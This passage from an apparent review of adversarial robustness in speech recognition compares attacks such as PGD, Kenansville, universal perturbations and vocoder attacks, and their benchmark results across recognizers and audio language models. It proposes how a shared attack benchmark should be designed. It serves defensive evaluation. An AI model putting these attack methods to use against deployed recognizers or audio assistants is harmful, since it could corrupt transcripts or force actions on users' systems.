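In 2019, the singular spectrum version made every recognizer get at least half of the words wrong by the time the mean squared error reached 0.01. If the samples ran from −1 to 1, the mean of $x^2$ can't exceed 1, so an error of 0.01 means an SNR of at most 20 decibels. For speech at a normal recording level, the SNR would be far lower. Much of the original success could then have come from the SNR range in which Olivier and Raj also saw errors. The listening results would still conflict, because Abdullah and colleagues heard no loss of quality at that error.

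The task was different too. A recognizer given a single word has no surrounding sentence to help identify it, and any mistake counts as a success for the attack. According to *Attacks as Defenses* (2022), which uses related attacks to build audio tests that tell people from machines, some mistakes that Kenansville causes sound similar to the original word. Such mistakes may do little to hide a conversation from someone searching transcripts for keywords.

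The disagreement would be easy to settle. The attack needs no gradients and few queries, so one team could run both versions on both sets of recordings and report both measures. With a shared benchmark, the second team would have started from the first team's recordings.

### Shared tools for speech

Olivier and Raj released their code as robust_speech, a package built on the SpeechBrain toolkit. Researchers can use it to repeat the attacks from the 2022 comparison, including Kenansville and the masked attack by Qin and colleagues. According to its GitHub documentation, it supports CTC models, transducers and wav2vec 2.0, prepares LibriSpeech data, and can run attacks during both training and testing. It requires version 1.10.1 (from 2021) or earlier of the PyTorch library, so anyone who wants to test current recognizers with it would probably have to update it first.

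A newer package works with recognizers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models. In one example in PyPI's *Adversarial robustness toolkit for Hugging Face ASR models*, ten steps of PGD raise the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 5.5% to 61.0%. The Carlini-Wagner attack and perturbations hidden by masking are planned but not yet included. These are the attacks that matter most for forcing a chosen command with a change that is hard to hear.

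*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest shared test. It covers 114 kinds of disturbance, including background noise, echo, sound effects, accents, distant microphones and synthetic voices, in English and Spanish. Two of its tests are untargeted adversarial attacks. One uses PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each recording, while the other computes a single universal perturbation on one set of recordings and adds it to others. The SNR ranges from 10 to 40 decibels. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the WER on English speech.

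| Recognizer | PGD on each recording | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| HuBERT XL | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper large | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Canary 1B | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Parakeet transducer 1.1B | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Whisper base | 88.5 | 2.7 |

Among the nine English recognizers in the main comparison, wav2vec 2.0 large was the most robust to PGD and the least robust to the universal perturbation. Whisper base had the opposite rankings. Shah and colleagues average the two results, which puts wav2vec 2.0 large first, but an attacker would choose whichever attack works better. Croce and colleagues mention the same criticism of DEEPSEC, an early image benchmark that reported average damage across attacks instead of the worst case.

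Shah and colleagues (2024) conclude that CTC models resist attacks better than encoder-decoders, whereas Olivier and Raj (2022) found the reverse. The 2022 comparison is better controlled on this point because it matched each encoder-decoder with a CTC model that had the same encoder. Most of the CTC models in the 2024 test belong to the wav2vec family, so their results may have more to do with pretraining than with CTC. Parakeet's results support this interpretation, since its CTC and transducer versions did almost equally badly under PGD.

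The test also shows that ordinary noise is a poor substitute for attacks. Of the nine models, Whisper large performed best under the non-adversarial disturbances and wav2vec 2.0 large performed worst.

*Speech Robust Bench* has no targeted attacks, so it can't show whether someone could force a chosen command. Its main results cover existing recognizers without any added defence, which leaves open whether a defence would survive an attacker who knows about it. Its universal attack also misses a serious weakness. The attack raised the WER of a medium Whisper model by only 3.7 points, yet Raina and colleagues made a medium Whisper model transcribe nothing almost every time with one short clip.

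No leaderboard for attacks on speech recognition has become a common reference in the way RobustBench has, though someone may maintain one that is regularly updated. The three teams that tested defences for Whisper in 2026 each put together their own comparison.

### What a benchmark would have to fix

A speech benchmark would first need a list of recognizers with public parameters, from several families. Olivier and Raj had to leave out transducers because SpeechBrain offered no pretrained one. The list would also have to specify the decoder, its settings, and the numerical precision. An attack that works with greedy decoding can fail with beam search, and many of Pizarro and colleagues' examples stopped working when the precision changed.

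The choice of recordings can change how models rank on robustness. Shah and colleagues found most wav2vec models considerably more robust on TED talks than on LibriSpeech's audiobooks, while Whisper and Canary were more robust on the audiobooks. Attacks also did more damage in Spanish than in English, and on LibriSpeech they raised Whisper large's error rate more for women than for men. A benchmark that uses only English audiobooks would miss the differences between languages and between types of recording.

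Targeted and untargeted attacks need separate rankings. For targeted attacks, the organizers would publish the target texts. These would include short commands and full sentences, common and unusual wording, and lengths that don't always match the original. The organizers would report exact matches as well as the WER against both the target and the true text.

No measure of distortion accurately predicts what people hear, but a benchmark can still set limits that everyone uses. Croce and colleagues accept that resisting small pixel changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The organizers of a speech benchmark could report results at limits of 20, 30 and 40 decibels, which would be more informative than using one limit. They could also have people listen to a small sample.

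Studies also need a common rule for the attack budget, since PGD ran for 100 steps in Olivier and Raj's test but only 40 in Xie and colleagues'. The fairest measure is probably the number of gradient computations, including those used in restarts. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), fixes the budget and keeps the best perturbation found within it, even if the attack later moved to a worse one. It compares each attack with the best result from all attacks at every perturbation size, and an attack that matches the best result throughout scores 1. Using this method on speech would have shown how far PGD fell short of the best known results on the Transformers.

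Defences that use randomness or rounding must be tested with adaptive attacks, which nobody can fully standardize. The organizers could accept attacks from outsiders, as RobustBench does, and look for signs that an attack's search failed. One sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Another is that an attacker does less damage when allowed to change the audio more, as happened in Prescott and colleagues' first test of codecs. The results should also include the undefended recognizer's accuracy on ordinary speech, so that readers can see how much the defence reduces it. Attacks played through a loudspeaker would need their own ranking, with fixed equipment and rooms.

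### Objections to a fixed benchmark

Researchers who know the test in advance may design defences that pass it but fail against other attacks. In Liao and colleagues' tests, adversarial training protected versions of Whisper well against PGD but hardly at all against the vocoder attack. A benchmark that used only PGD would have made those models look almost secure. Attacks can also overfit to a benchmark. Image researchers tested new attacks so often on the same two defended models that, on one of them, the top two attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points.

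This is a good reason to keep adding attacks to a benchmark, but a weak argument against having one. Without a benchmark, researchers choose their own attacks, which are often weaker. AutoAttack lowered the reported robustness of almost every defence that Croce and colleagues examined. Keeping a benchmark up to date is the harder problem, because someone has to add the vocoder attack and each later attack and run them on every listed model, and even RobustBench has slowed down.

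A second objection is that stored adversarial examples can't show whether a new defence survives a direct attack. Shah and colleagues released most of their altered recordings but no adversarial ones, because the attacker has to compute those separately for each recognizer. The organizers would therefore have to distribute clean recordings and attack code, and require researchers to submit their models. Companies that keep their recognizers secret could take part only in a black-box ranking, which would provide less evidence of how secure those recognizers are.

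Some speech recognizers are built into large language models. When the language model only writes the transcript, the same error rates still apply, although each gradient step takes more computation. But some audio models answer a spoken request without producing a transcript. An attack on such a model succeeds if it changes the answer or the action, and there may be no single correct text to compare the response with. The success rate can also depend heavily on the test requests. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), the average success rate of one attack on audio language models was 70.5% with one standard set of requests and 46.4% with another. A transcription benchmark could already cover models that write transcripts, but models that answer without one would need separate tasks and a separate definition of success.
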